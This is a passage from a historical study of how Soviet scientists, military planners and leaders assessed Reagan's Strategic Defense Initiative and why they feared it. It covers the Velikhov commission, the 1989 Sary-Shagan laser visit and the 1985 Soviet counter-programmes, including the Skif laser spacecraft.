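Shortly after Reagan's announcement, the Military-Industrial Commission asked a group under Velikhov to evaluate the state of directed-energy technology. The group's members were scientists and representatives of the armed forces and the defence industry. According to Podvig, their main conclusion was that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of weapons based on these technologies before about 2000.

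The commission's report has not surfaced. Podvig takes the finding from his 2002 interview with Nikolai Detinov, co-author of a book on how Moscow made its arms-control decisions, and from a December 1986 memorandum in the Kataev papers. The memorandum is much closer in time to the events, but it was written to answer a speech by Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, about Soviet work on strategic defence. A Soviet official rebutting that speech would naturally want to say that beam weapons were far off.

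There is still some reason to trust the memorandum. It appears to be the one that Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, dates to 24 December 1986 and attributes to Kataev. In it Kataev admitted to his superiors that a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, which Moscow did not concede publicly until 1989. He would probably have omitted this if he had been writing a whitewash.

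The finding covered only directed-energy weapons, not the kinetic interceptors that the Americans came to favour for a first defence and that Chelomei had wanted to put in orbit. It was also a forecast about timing. Reagan himself had said that the task might not be finished before the end of the century, so a Soviet official could accept both Velikhov's date and Reagan's without contradiction. The American Physical Society's panel was equally cautious, putting an informed decision a decade or more away. None of them had shown that the weapons could not be built, and Soviet planners had to think about missiles that would still be in service in the 1990s.

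### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Velikhov and his colleagues made their case publicly through the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat. Less than a month after Reagan's speech, members of the Academy of Sciences met to discuss the proposal. Velikhov recalls that this was difficult because secrecy rules and the lack of a government position kept them from using all their arguments. Drafts of a report were circulating in Moscow before the end of 1983. The working group for *Strategic and International-Political Consequences of Creating a Space-Based Antimissile System* included Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Institute of Space Research and the committee's deputy chairman. According to Westwick, Sagdeev led the study with Andrei Kokoshin, a defence analyst. The committee published a version of the study in 1984 and a book, *Weaponry in space*, in 1986.

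Podvig thinks it "almost certain" that the secret commission reached conclusions very close to the public ones. This is plausible because Velikhov was behind both, but it is still an inference, and the public reports also served other purposes. FitzGerald, who read Soviet publications intended for domestic readers, describes the 1984 report in *Soviet Views on SDI* (1987) as a "laundry list" of technical, economic, military and political reasons why SDI was infeasible, and finds nothing in it that conflicted with the Politburo's line. The committee also argued that the system would be dangerous, set off a new arms race and make nuclear war more likely. A defence that let some missiles through could still be dangerous, but a committee that wanted to stop SDI had reason to argue both that it would fail and that it was dangerous, and no obvious reason to publish evidence against either claim.

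The scientists openly acted as advocates. *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD* quotes Sagdeev telling an American magazine in April 1984 that he and his colleagues had made "a detailed analysis", from which he drew a political warning about first strikes. The newspaper article *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’* describes a Moscow press conference in December 1985 at which he and Velikhov appeared with a deputy chief of the General Staff. Velikhov said that his country was "not getting involved in any adventures" like SDI and promised countermeasures twice as cost-effective. Five months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a large programme of research on missile defence and space weapons. Velikhov may have meant only that nobody intended to deploy such a system, but his statement would have misled listeners.

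A year later the scientists presented a study of countermeasures at another press conference. *The World* (1986), a Los Angeles Times news summary of 19 December, called it the first detailed statement of possible Soviet responses. The panel judged the American system fragile and complex, and proposed to defeat it with orbiting mines, lasers and new missiles for "a fraction" of its cost. The idea was sound enough, and many American critics shared it, but both they and the panel were guessing about the cost.

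Soviet and American critics also knew each other's work well. Velikhov's circle was discussing limits on space weapons with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences before Reagan's speech. Westwick found the 1983 draft of the Soviet report among the papers of Hans Bethe, a leading American physicist who opposed SDI. The Federation of American Scientists (1984), an arms-control group, reported that the Soviet committee's leaders included scientists "of genuine stature" and that the committee was sending a delegation to a hearing organised by Senator Edward Kennedy. By March 1987 the Federation had its own agreement with the committee (Federation of American Scientists, 1987). Velikhov says American opponents of SDI cited the Soviet book in the congressional debate.

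Soviet critics also drew on American opinion. When Kokoshin argued in 1983 that a reliable defence was doubtful, he cited the doubts of "the overwhelming majority of American specialists". The agreement between Soviet and American critics therefore should not be treated as two independent findings. The independent part of the Soviet case is the experience with lasers before 1983, but the public reports could include little about it.

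### How strong the claims were

Soviet writers also made claims of very different strength. FitzGerald notes that Kokoshin called a reliable space-based defence doubtful, practically impossible and impossible on different occasions. Alexei Arbatov, an expert on strategic arms at a Moscow institute, limited his doubts to "the foreseeable future". Velikhov was categorical, but he was ruling out an "absolutely impregnable" defence. Shabanov, who had chaired the review of Chelomei's plan, likewise wrote that a system able to stop 100 per cent of missiles was an illusion.

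Almost everyone in the American technical debate would have agreed with that. These statements about perfection did not rule out the partial defence that worried Soviet planners. The commission's estimate of about 2000 is more informative than the stronger-sounding public claims because it concerned actual weapons and a date.

FitzGerald's account also suggests that some of the confidence came from doctrine. In a speech at Tula in January 1977, Brezhnev denied that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority for a first strike. Soviet military writers afterwards treated such superiority as unattainable, since offensive weapons would keep their advantage over defences. Anyone who accepted this could conclude that SDI would fail without assessing its technology. Shabanov argued in a similar way, appealing to the history of armed combat to show that a perfect defence was illusory. FitzGerald argues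 that Soviet leaders would hardly have misled their own officers on such a scale, and she is probably right that many of them believed the doctrine, but that belief was not a technical appraisal of SDI.

Signatures on public appeals are even weaker evidence. An open letter "To All The World's Scientists" supported the Soviet proposals for peace in space. *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, a hostile article in the American magazine Reason, lists designers of Soviet space weapons among the signatories. One of them was Chelomei, who had asked Brezhnev for a missile defence in orbit a few years earlier.

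### The military's studies, and the case for more research

The armed forces did their own assessments, at levels from the defence minister down to departments of the services' research institutes, but much less is known about them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, recalled meetings between the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and the president of the Academy of Sciences, Anatoly Aleksandrov, which Podvig thinks took place in 1983. Kataev's notes describe a briefing by an "SDI study group" of the Air Defence Forces in December 1985. The leadership had approved its first large response to SDI several months earlier, so the briefing can't have informed that decision. Podvig describes the overall assessment in the Soviet studies as sceptical, but he doesn't quote any military report that would show how sceptical the military analysts were or what they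 assumed about American progress.

According to Detinov, the internal reports that doubted the weapons also recommended continuing research on them. This was consistent, because if beam weapons might arrive in about 17 years, a country that stopped its research would have trouble judging whether its rival was getting closer, and could fall behind if the forecast was wrong. Podvig thinks the recommendation may also have helped the defence industry ministries argue for their own programmes. He finds that the ministries' decisions normally did not consider whether new defences would be destabilising.

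Velikhov's commission was unlikely in any case to call for a stop to Soviet beam-weapon research, because the military and the industry both had representatives on it and its chairman helped run the research. Velikhov worked on it even though he doubted that beam weapons would soon be useful. In *Reference note*, a February 1987 memorandum on the laser site at Sary-Shagan, he called himself the scientific director of "these works".

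Not every institute shared his doubts. The Ministry of General Machine Building had a central analysis institute, TsNIIMash. Zarubin, the historian of the laser programme, told Westwick in 2006 that it was a main source of "hotheads" who took the offensive possibilities of SDI seriously. One of the ministry's design bureaus had designed its own space battle stations, including one meant to strike targets on the ground, so its engineers may have found it easy to believe that the Americans were planning something similar. Zarubin was a laser specialist describing a rival institute, and the word "hotheads" may reflect that rivalry. But even the sceptics' published 1984 report had a chapter on space weapons that could hit targets on the ground.

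### Sary-Shagan, as Washington saw it

American officials made the opposite mistake about Soviet lasers. Sary-Shagan, near Lake Balkhash, was the main Soviet test range for missile defence. Editions of *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's illustrated booklet on Soviet forces, showed an artist's drawing of a laser beam rising from a building there. The 1985 edition said the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites. In a joint report that year, the Defense and State Departments added that the lasers might be used against ballistic missiles in the future. Gates repeated the charges in his November 1986 speech.

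Velikhov wanted to disprove them, so in February 1987 he proposed that Gorbachev invite five to eight American scientists and journalists to see the buildings. Akhromeyev was undecided, and the commander of the Air Defence Forces was opposed. Central Committee staff advised refusal in an undated note, *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. They wrote that visitors would see equipment from the early 1970s and conclude that the Soviet Union was either very backward or insincere. Their "key point" was that it was "absolutely unclear why we have to prove our lack of means" to devalue SDI. They apparently saw some advantage in letting Washington overestimate Soviet capabilities, even though American officials were using that overestimate to justify SDI.

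The party leadership refused on 12 February. Its resolution, *About the proposal of comrade Y. P Velikhov* (CPSU Central Committee, 1987), enclosed a note by three senior officials, who pointed out that visitors would pass parts of Moscow's new missile defence and a new anti-aircraft system. They also mentioned plans to build an experimental anti-satellite module, Gamma, by 1991. Hoffman concludes that the only thing to hide at Sary-Shagan was how far behind Soviet technology was, but the documents list these other things as well.

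On 8 July 1989, Velikhov brought ten Americans to the site. They included three members of Congress, two reporters and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, but no laser expert. They had about three hours there and took more than 100 photographs. Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, record 19 ruby lasers averaging 5 watts each and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser that delivered only one or two kilowatts to the device that aimed the beam. The computer used punched cards. The staff used the lasers to track aircraft fitted with reflectors up to 70 km away, but had never managed to track a satellite continuously.

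Even a perfect beam 30 centimetres wide carrying all 20 kilowatts would, by the brightness formula, have delivered only about 50 watts per square metre at 500 km. Sunlight is more than 20 times as intense. Von Hippel also gave good reasons to reject the suspicion that the hosts had hidden a stronger laser elsewhere in the building. Its beam would have had to use the same small, uncooled mirror, and the optics were exposed to dust that a powerful beam would have burned into their reflective coating.

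The Pentagon did not change its estimate. A spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989) that the delegation's videotape "just confirms" the official view and that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon arms-control adviser, called the delegation's findings irresponsible because the visitors had seen only a small part of a much larger effort. The delegation replied that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to harm a satellite in orbit.

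The spokesman's claim is hard to defend for the equipment in the videotape, but Gaffney had a point. The Soviet note of 1987 lists Omega-2M, a gas laser of about 0.7 megawatts at the same test range, which is missing from the visitors' record. If the delegation was counting the one or two kilowatts that left the building, its threshold was between 1 and 2 megawatts, and Omega-2M was not far below that. The Central Committee staff described Omega-2M as an air-defence weapon with no connection to space, and the documents contain no indication that it could track a satellite.

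The American view of the site's purpose was also more accurate than the Soviet denials. The Soviet government had said publicly that the complex only tracked satellites, and the visitors' hosts told them it was for laser radar research. In their note, the Central Committee staff called Terra-3K, the carbon dioxide laser's complex, a mock-up of a guidance system for laser weapons and admitted that any specialist would see it was not a measuring device.

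## Why a doubtful defence still looked dangerous to Moscow

A Soviet official could accept the Velikhov commission's estimate that beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000 and still fear SDI. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might stop a small one. The lasers might be able to burn targets on the ground. The Americans might solve problems that Soviet engineers had failed to solve, and even if they didn't, the attempt was an affront to a country that had spent heavily to match them. SDI was also convenient to denounce. These explanations are compatible, so the evidence mostly bears on how much each one explains.

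### Weakened retaliation

Andropov gave the first explanation in Pravda on 27 March 1983, four days after Reagan's speech. As FitzGerald quotes him, he granted that laymen might find the proposal attractive, but called it "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union" because Washington was also improving its offensive missiles. The United States could destroy most of the Soviet force on the ground with those missiles, then use the defence against whatever was left.

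Even a mediocre defence could stop most of a retaliatory strike if a first strike had already destroyed most of the Soviet force, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads, and that the American defence can engage 1,000 warheads and stops 80 per cent of those it engages. If the Soviet Union launches everything, the defence stops 800 warheads, or 8 per cent of the attack, and 9,200 arrive. If the United States strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the Soviet force, the defence can engage all 1,000 surviving warheads, and only 200 arrive.

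Soviet planners could make up for this by spending more. To land 1,000 warheads after an American first strike, they would need 1,800 surviving warheads, since the defence would still stop 800. If only a tenth of the force survived, they would need an arsenal of 18,000. It would probably be cheaper to raise the share that survives from 10 to 18 per cent, for example by putting more missiles on trucks, trains and submarines.

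Alexei Arbatov, the Moscow arms expert, made the same argument in 1984. He wrote that a space-based defence would have much more trouble stopping a massive, coordinated strike than a "scattered" one by a country whose missiles and communications had already been hit. Gorbachev also made the argument in a 1985 interview with Time, in which he dismissed complete protection as "sheer fantasy" but said that even a limited system would be very dangerous.

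American intelligence analysts reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences. In a 1983 estimate that Podvig quotes, they wrote that Moscow probably would not have much confidence in its defences against a full American attack, but would see "considerable value in reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". The argument was therefore more than a Soviet debating point. But the estimate is an American guess about Soviet thinking, and doesn't show that Soviet leaders privately expected the United States to strike first.

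There are good reasons to doubt that Soviet leaders expected an American first strike. Even if a defence stopped 800 of 1,000 retaliating warheads, the remaining 200 could destroy most of the largest American cities, and a president who expected that would have little reason to feel safe. Lambeth and Lewis (1988), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, judged that SDI would not take away the Soviet ability to retaliate against American cities for at least several decades, if ever. They also doubted that Moscow believed its own talk of a first strike, since Congress, the American public and the NATO allies would have resisted such a strategy.

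The example also assumes a very successful first strike. If 2,000 warheads survive it, 1,200 get through the defence. In *A Shield, Not a Sword* (1988), a Heritage Foundation paper, Samuel Cohen, known as the father of the neutron bomb, counted 1,040 American warheads on land-based missiles accurate and powerful enough to attack Soviet silos. The Soviet Union had 1,398 large land-based missiles, and he thought the United States would need at least three warheads for each, or about 4,200 in all. Even if each of the 1,040 had destroyed a missile, 358 would have survived, along with the submarines.

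This count is a strong objection to any first strike in 1988, but the defence would not have been ready until the 1990s at the earliest. Soviet commentators always described the danger as SDI combined with weapons that the United States was still introducing, such as the MX and the submarine-launched Trident II missiles. They worried about what the defence and these missiles could do together once both were finished.

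A weaker deterrent can also harm a government that is never attacked. Lambeth and Lewis thought Moscow might fear that a defence would make Washington bolder in a crisis. They recalled that in the early 1960s an American first strike could have destroyed most Soviet nuclear forces, and linked that imbalance to the Soviet humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis. A partial defence would also have removed the option of a small nuclear strike, since a handful of warheads might not get through, leaving the Soviet Union to choose between a very large attack and none. This argument seems more plausible than the one about a surprise attack, though Soviet leaders rarely made it in public.

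### Lasers aimed at the ground

Westwick thinks that historians have neglected a different Soviet fear, that SDI's weapons could attack targets on the ground. Soviet officials usually called them "space-strike weapons", a term the Soviet military had coined for devices in orbit that could hit ground targets as well as missiles in flight. He argues that the officials meant the term literally. A missile from the United States took about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, while light from a laser in low orbit would reach the ground in a few milliseconds.

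Westwick gives the example of an orbiting 25-megawatt laser that could put a kilojoule on each square centimetre of a rising missile. The same energy at ground level would be far more than enough to set fire to buildings or kill people. American designers were also discussing nuclear weapons that would channel an explosion in one direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton bomb 36,000 km up would send out a microwave beam that could ruin electronics over an area larger than Moscow. Westwick points out that such weapons did not fit existing deterrence theory, because a Soviet leader would find it hard to justify a nuclear attack on New York in response to microwaves.

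Even the sceptics on the Committee of Soviet Scientists took the offensive potential of space weapons seriously. They wrote in a 1983 draft that a space-based system could serve as a direct weapon of attack, and the published version emphasised that beams could blind command centres and disrupt communications at the start of a war. Gorbachev (1985) wrote in a private letter to Reagan of 10 June, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation as *Cold War: Gorbachev to Reagan*, that the Americans talked about defence but were developing "a new strategic offensive weapon" for use in space. He saw no difference between a first strike with missiles and one with lasers, except that the laser strike would be practically instant.

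Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had come to a similar view two weeks earlier. They worked at R&D Associates, a think tank with close ties to the nuclear establishment, and Latter had introduced the idea of putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. They calculated how much heat a group of laser satellites could deliver to a patch of ground, allowing for the spread of the beam and turbulence in the air. They looked at what would catch fire, including people's clothing, and concluded that cities would "almost certainly" burn down.

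Latter and Martinelli considered a Soviet system attacking American cities. They believed that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn a city in minutes and the whole country in minutes to hours. They also thought the United States could deter such an attack only by threatening to retaliate. If they were right, SDI would replace one kind of deterrence with another instead of ending it.

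Cohen calls their seven-page paper "very tentative" and notes their warning that almost every statement in it needed further study. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword* gives a figure that is easier to check: a laser system able to handle 1,400 missiles could start more than a million fires in 12 hours. About 6,400 fires broke out in the United States each day at the time. A million fires in 12 hours is about 23 a second. The earlier calculation for idealised lasers put between 16 and 26 of them within range of the missiles at once, so each would have to start about one fire a second. In that second it could deliver 3 kilojoules to each square centimetre if the air absorbed nothing. The claim is therefore reasonable for such lasers in clear weather, though nobody had built them.

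The newspaper article argues that beams able to go up through the atmosphere can also come down through it. This is true of ground-based lasers that bounce light off mirrors in space, since they have to use light that passes through air. The argument is less convincing for an orbiting laser that only needs to hit missiles above most of the atmosphere. Clouds would block either kind. Robert English, an American opponent of SDI whom Cohen quotes, replied that an attacker, unlike a defender, can wait for a clear day. Cohen called it ridiculous to wait for good weather once a war had begun, and added that the United States had no policy of striking first. His answer about the weather assumes a war already under way, but the Soviets feared a surprise attack at a time the Americans had chosen.

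### Capability and intent

Soviet complaints eventually had some effect in Washington. After Gorbachev raised space-strike weapons at the Geneva summit in November 1985, Nitze told Secretary of State George Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced". The State Department had already asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences for technical advice, and in March 1986 the physicists Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin briefed it on the offensive uses of SDI.

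The physicists considered lasers an inefficient way to start fires and useless against missile silos. Aircraft and submarines in port were more likely targets. The most potent use might be to blind soldiers or civilians over large areas, a suggestion that troubled two of the briefing's reviewers. Overall, the physicists concluded that space-strike weapons were technically feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Shultz had suggested that the United States might negotiate limits on such weapons while keeping SDI. The physicists saw no need to, because American officials could credibly say that offence was neither the emphasis nor the intent of SDI.

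They also acknowledged that this raised "'intent vs. capability' issues". Gorbachev had already rejected any appeal to intent in his letter, writing that "any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities" and that neither side could rely on assurances when its security was at stake. Reagan replied in November 1985 that he agreed such matters could not be taken on faith, and then assured Gorbachev that the United States did not intend to use SDI to gain an advantage.

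Besides good intentions, the American case rested on the fact that the United States could already destroy any Soviet city with nuclear missiles, so the ability to burn one with lasers would add little. By that measure, the physicists were probably right to rank the new capability well below nuclear weapons. The Soviet reply would be that lasers added two things: they would remove the half hour of warning, and they could attack a few chosen targets without setting off a nuclear war. The briefing, as Westwick describes it, compared destructive power and mostly left out the value of surprise.

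Each government judged the other's programme more strictly than its own. In the same letter Gorbachev asked Reagan to believe that the Soviet Union "does not develop attack space weapons", although according to Podvig, Soviet designers had been working on an orbiting laser to attack satellites since 1976. American officials had taken the buildings at Sary-Shagan as evidence of a weapon, yet they asked Moscow to trust their description of SDI. Cohen argued that SDI was purely defensive, but he undermined that American assurance in the same paper by recommending that its lasers be explored as battlefield weapons for NATO, including lasers fired from low orbit. He had in mind conventional wars outside the Soviet Union, but a general in Moscow had no reason to assume that an orbiting laser would be used only there.

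It is hard to say how many people in Moscow feared space-strike weapons. Westwick attributes the fear to certain parts of the military and to the design bureaus, and names Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff as one of the main believers. Chervov helped draft arms-control documents, which would explain why the issue kept appearing in Soviet negotiating texts. But Lambeth and Lewis found that the specialised military press was calm, although its readers had most reason to worry about lasers in orbit. The Soviet Air Force's monthly magazine ran six long articles on military space programmes without using the term "space strike weapons", and one of its writers described beam weapons in space as "a matter for the very distant future". In 1984 and 1985, the air defence forces' monthly carried one article on SDI and about a dozen on American cruise missiles and tactical aircraft.

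### The American record

Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet position did not come from any fear of "falling behind technologically", though he was unlikely to admit such a fear to the American president. Westwick cites Soviet respect for American engineering as a reason for the alarm, as do Lambeth and Lewis. Westwick also notes that the United States had kept producing new military technologies, from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile. Soviet officials had to weigh the physicists' doubts about SDI against that record.

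After the head of the SDI programme claimed "remarkable progress", General Sergei Lebedev of the Soviet General Staff said, "We have to believe him, in order to be on the safe side." Lebedev agreed with the sceptics that SDI did not look feasible yet, but said it might reach a stage at which nobody could stop it. He was speaking to an American journalist, however, and had an obvious interest in encouraging Americans to stop the programme early.

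His caution was reasonable given the costs. Lambeth and Lewis cite an estimate that the Soviet Union would have to spend the equivalent of about $12 billion over two decades to keep its missiles able to penetrate an American defence of kinetic weapons in orbit. That was a small part of its defence budget, but nearly as much as re-equipping the air force with the new MiG-29 fighter would cost. Building a similar defence of its own could cost ten times as much or more. A planner who thought SDI would probably fail might still pay the smaller sum as insurance, but would resent the expense. Gorbachev may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that the programme was destabilising from the start, "regardless even of its final results", and argued that uncertainty alone would make both countries build more and better weapons.

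SDI research could also produce useful weapons even if the defence failed. In a 1986 interview Velikhov, the most prominent Soviet critic of SDI's feasibility, expressed "serious apprehensions" about American advances in computers, accuracy and miniaturisation. He thought these advances might one day let the United States attack Soviet nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Lambeth and Lewis mention more immediate possibilities, including defence against shorter-range missiles in Europe and better sensors for finding tanks far behind the front. These spin-offs may be the best reason for a sceptic who understood the technology to worry, since they did not require the lasers, satellites and software to work together as a shield.

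But the American record also gave Moscow some reason for comfort. The United States had begun defending its territory several times since the 1940s, and those defences were usually the first thing it cut when budgets were tight. Lambeth and Lewis thought that a knowledgeable Soviet observer could sensibly bet that SDI would not last, although its new organisation and large budget made the precedent a less certain guide. Soviet commentators answered the comparison with the Moon landings by saying that the Apollo engineers had only had to overcome gravity, whereas SDI would face an opponent trying to defeat it. The past successes of American engineers showed that they could build difficult machines, but were weaker evidence that they could build one that would work against a determined enemy.

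### Lost parity and the ABM Treaty

In the 1980s most American analysts attributed the Soviet reaction mainly to prestige. As Westwick summarises their argument, the Soviet Union felt it had earned equal standing with the United States in 1945 and then lost it to the atomic bomb. It regained rough equality around 1970 after great sacrifices, and SDI threatened to take that equality away again.

Lambeth and Lewis explained Moscow's short-term concern mainly by the threat to Soviet standing. Military power was the only field in which the Soviet Union could claim equality with the United States, and they thought its nuclear arsenal mattered more to its standing than all of its allies. If other governments believed that Reagan might make missiles obsolete, the Soviet arsenal would lose some of its political value long before any interceptor was in orbit. FitzGerald's Soviet sources fit this account.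 Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, wrote in 1985 that equality had demanded enormous efforts from the Soviet people, who would not let anyone disrupt it. In November 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Sees ‘Star Wars’ Causing Tensions to Soar*, Gorbachev told a group of Nobel laureates that SDI had a "clearly imperial tilt" towards military and technological superiority.

FitzGerald shows that Soviet military writers used "parity" in a precise sense, to mean that either side could still deliver an annihilating blow after suffering a first strike. Saying that SDI threatened parity in this sense is the same as arguing that it would weaken Soviet retaliation. So a marshal who complained about lost parity may have meant status, surviving warheads, or both, and his words alone aren't enough to tell which. Lambeth and Lewis, who had no internal documents to settle the question,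 inferred the importance of prestige from the intensity of the campaign against SDI and from their own doubts about the military threat. Officials seldom say that they are acting for prestige, so this explanation is hard to confirm and even harder to rule out.

The sense of betrayal over the ABM Treaty is better supported by what Soviet leaders wrote. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Politburo only gradually accepted that missile defences destabilise deterrence. In his letter, Gorbachev called the treaty "the only correct conclusion", said that it alone had made limits on nuclear weapons possible, and complained that the mere announcement of SDI contradicted it. Westwick adds a grievance missing from the letter, that Moscow had come to accept the American case for deterrence and Washington was now turning away from it.

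The betrayal was less one-sided than Gorbachev suggested. The essay also notes that scientists and engineers in both countries kept working on lasers and particle beams after 1972. Lambeth and Lewis doubted that Moscow had ever accepted vulnerability as its propagandists claimed, given its spending on missile defence, air defence and shelters. But the treaty did allow research, and a government that has been stretching an agreement can still sincerely resent a rival for leaving it. The Soviet Union had built its forces on the assumption that defences would stay very limited, and it would have lost a good deal if they had not.

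### Propaganda and bargaining

Attacking SDI was also useful to Moscow. In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban weapons in space and announced that it would stop testing its anti-satellite weapons. Podvig thinks these steps continued an earlier Soviet effort and that the publicity about Reagan's speech gave Moscow an opportunity to pursue it. At the time Moscow was campaigning mainly against the new American missiles in Europe. Lambeth and Lewis date the full campaign against SDI to the middle of 1984, after the first of those missiles had arrived and the European protests had lost momentum.

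The campaign appeared to be centrally directed. Soviet spokesmen repeated the same points, quoted American critics at length and told Europeans that the United States would shelter behind its shield while Europe suffered the war. Some of the points were inconsistent. When West German journalists once asked Alexei Arbatov why his country opposed a system that it said would not work and would ruin the American economy, he answered that the American working class would suffer first.

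FitzGerald and Lambeth disagree about how far to believe such statements. FitzGerald relied on publications for Soviet readers, arguing that leaders would hardly mislead their own officers, and cited an earlier remark by Lambeth in support. Lambeth and Lewis warned against treating every Soviet statement as sincere, and apparently cited another article by FitzGerald as an example of this mistake. FitzGerald's method is better for identifying what Soviet officers were supposed to think than for judging how worried they were. On the second question, the quiet tone of the specialist magazines deserves more weight than the speeches in Pravda.

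According to the bargaining explanation, Moscow exaggerated its fears to get something in return. Lambeth and Lewis believed that the Soviet leadership hoped to use American and European public opinion to stop SDI and so avoid paying for countermeasures. This would have been the cheapest solution for Moscow, whether or not the system would ever work.

Podvig finds no evidence that limiting SDI was the main Soviet goal when the arms talks resumed in 1985. If it had been, he argues, Moscow would have softened its positions on long-range missiles and on missiles in Europe in exchange, but it made no significant changes. Soviet negotiators treated space weapons as an obstacle they had to remove before discussing reductions. This is evidence against the idea that fear of SDI drove Soviet diplomacy in that period. It is weaker evidence that Moscow did not fear SDI, because a government that expected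 Congress or the European public to stop the programme had no reason to trade away its own missiles to stop it. Propaganda also cannot explain the worry that Gorbachev admitted privately to his advisers.

### Which fears needed a working shield

None of these reasons required anyone in Moscow to believe in a shield that would stop every missile. The argument about weakened retaliation depended most on the defence working, but it assumed only moderate success against a small and disorganised retaliatory strike. It might even be enough for the Americans to believe the defence would work. Arbatov wrote that a space-based defence would give the attacker "a possibility, or the illusion of a possibility" of escaping retaliation. If that belief led a president to start a war, the Soviet Union would be attacked even if the defence then failed as Soviet scientists had predicted.

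The fear that space-strike weapons could attack Soviet cities depended on beams powerful enough to get through the atmosphere, but not on a working missile defence. Parnas's objections to the software hardly apply to such attacks, because cities do not move or release decoys and the attacker can choose the time. The Velikhov commission's doubts apply in full, because they were about beam weapons. Someone who trusted the commission in 1985 had little reason to expect lasers to burn Moscow before 2000, but could still worry that rocket interceptors, which the commission had not assessed, would weaken Soviet retaliation in the 1990s.

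Soviet leaders who respected American engineering needed to see only a real chance that the sceptics were wrong, or that the research would lead to other weapons, to fear the programme. They could lose prestige if other governments believed in the shield, and could feel betrayed simply because the United States had decided to pursue one. They could also use the programme for propaganda and bargaining without believing that the shield would work.

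## Soviet weapons programmes in answer to SDI

The Soviet Union prepared two responses to SDI. In July 1985 its leaders approved a symmetric response, a large programme of research on missile defences and space weapons like those under study in the United States. In 1987 they approved an asymmetric response, which relied on cheaper ways of getting missiles past a defence or destroying its satellites. Podvig reconstructed both responses, mainly from the Kataev papers.

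### The decision of July 1985

The weapons industry was copying American projects before the leadership had a plan. On 27 November 1984, two weeks after the United States tested an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter, the government ordered a Soviet equivalent called Kontakt, a rocket that a MiG-31 would carry and fire at satellites as high as 600 km. The designers justified Kontakt with the older argument that the Soviet Union should have whatever the Americans had. They didn't present it as an answer to SDI, and the American missile was not part of SDI.

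By the summer of 1985 the defence ministries had combined their proposals, and on 15 July the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved them. The programme was to explore a "multi-layered defense system with ground-based and space-based elements" and create a technical base by 1995 in case the country needed to deploy such a system. The leaders did not commit to deploying anything, so someone who accepted the Velikhov commission's forecast about beam weapons could still approve the programme as a precaution.

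Podvig gives two more reasons for the decision. Washington was openly debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, and many in Moscow already thought the arms-control treaty system was collapsing. The Soviet leaders who worried that new defences would be destabilising also had no alternative plan.

The Ministry of Radio Industry ran the first of two packages, D-20, which covered ground-based defence. Its main project was A-135, a new version of the interceptor system that the ABM Treaty allowed around Moscow. The designers expected it to stop up to 35 Pershing II missiles, and a successor, A-235, to stop up to 80. Other projects were meant to protect missile silos and other military sites at close range. One of them, Sambo, apparently used metal rods to destroy a warhead just above a silo. A warhead is easier to hit at that range, but the silo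 would still have to withstand a nuclear blast.

The Ministry of General Machine Building ran the second package, SK-1000, which looked much more like SDI. It included four anti-satellite weapons: Skif, a laser in orbit; Kaskad, an orbiting station armed with interceptors; Kamin, a space mine that would wait near its target; and Naryad-V, an interceptor launched from the ground. Researchers would also study beam weapons against missiles in the boost phase and "space-strike weapons" against targets on Earth. Five weeks earlier, Gorbachev had assured Reagan that the Soviet Union was not developing attack weapons for space.

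Much of this work predated SDI. The government had first approved A-135 and A-235 in 1978. S-550, a movable defence for important sites, continued a project from the early 1960s. SK-1000 also included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite programme of the time, among them the Energiya heavy rocket, the Buran shuttle, the Mir space station, and satellites for navigation and communications. Podvig thinks the industry saw the anti-SDI label as a way to get more reliable funding. Lewis (1986), in *Possible Soviet Responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a RAND catalogue of options, had already suggested that Moscow might use SDI as an "excuse" to pursue older military goals. He also warned American readers against assuming that a single Soviet actor was behind every Soviet weapon.

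The list of projects is a poor measure of how strongly Moscow reacted to SDI. Kamin and Naryad-V were new, and some older projects got more support or earlier deadlines, but most of the expensive projects would have gone ahead even if Reagan had never given his speech.

### The Skif laser spacecraft

Skif came closer to orbit than any other weapon in SK-1000. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Energia design organisation, which had built the Soyuz spacecraft, began studying Skif and Kaskad in 1976. The original plan was to base both on the Salyut space station and have Buran bring fuel and maintenance crews. The magazine quotes the space historian Asif Siddiqi, who calls the effort "a real space weapons program" on the strength of archival research by Konstantin Lantratov, a former press officer in the Russian space industry.

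By 1984 Skif had produced no hardware, because nobody had a laser suitable for use in space. In August the ministry therefore ordered a demonstration spacecraft, Skif-D, which would carry a laser of about one megawatt developed for an aircraft. This was a gas-dynamic laser, which gets its energy from hot gas expanding at high speed through nozzles. In orbit the escaping gas would push the spacecraft, so the designers needed an exhaust system without recoil. The laser could not attack satellites, and the designers planned to choose the actual weapon later.

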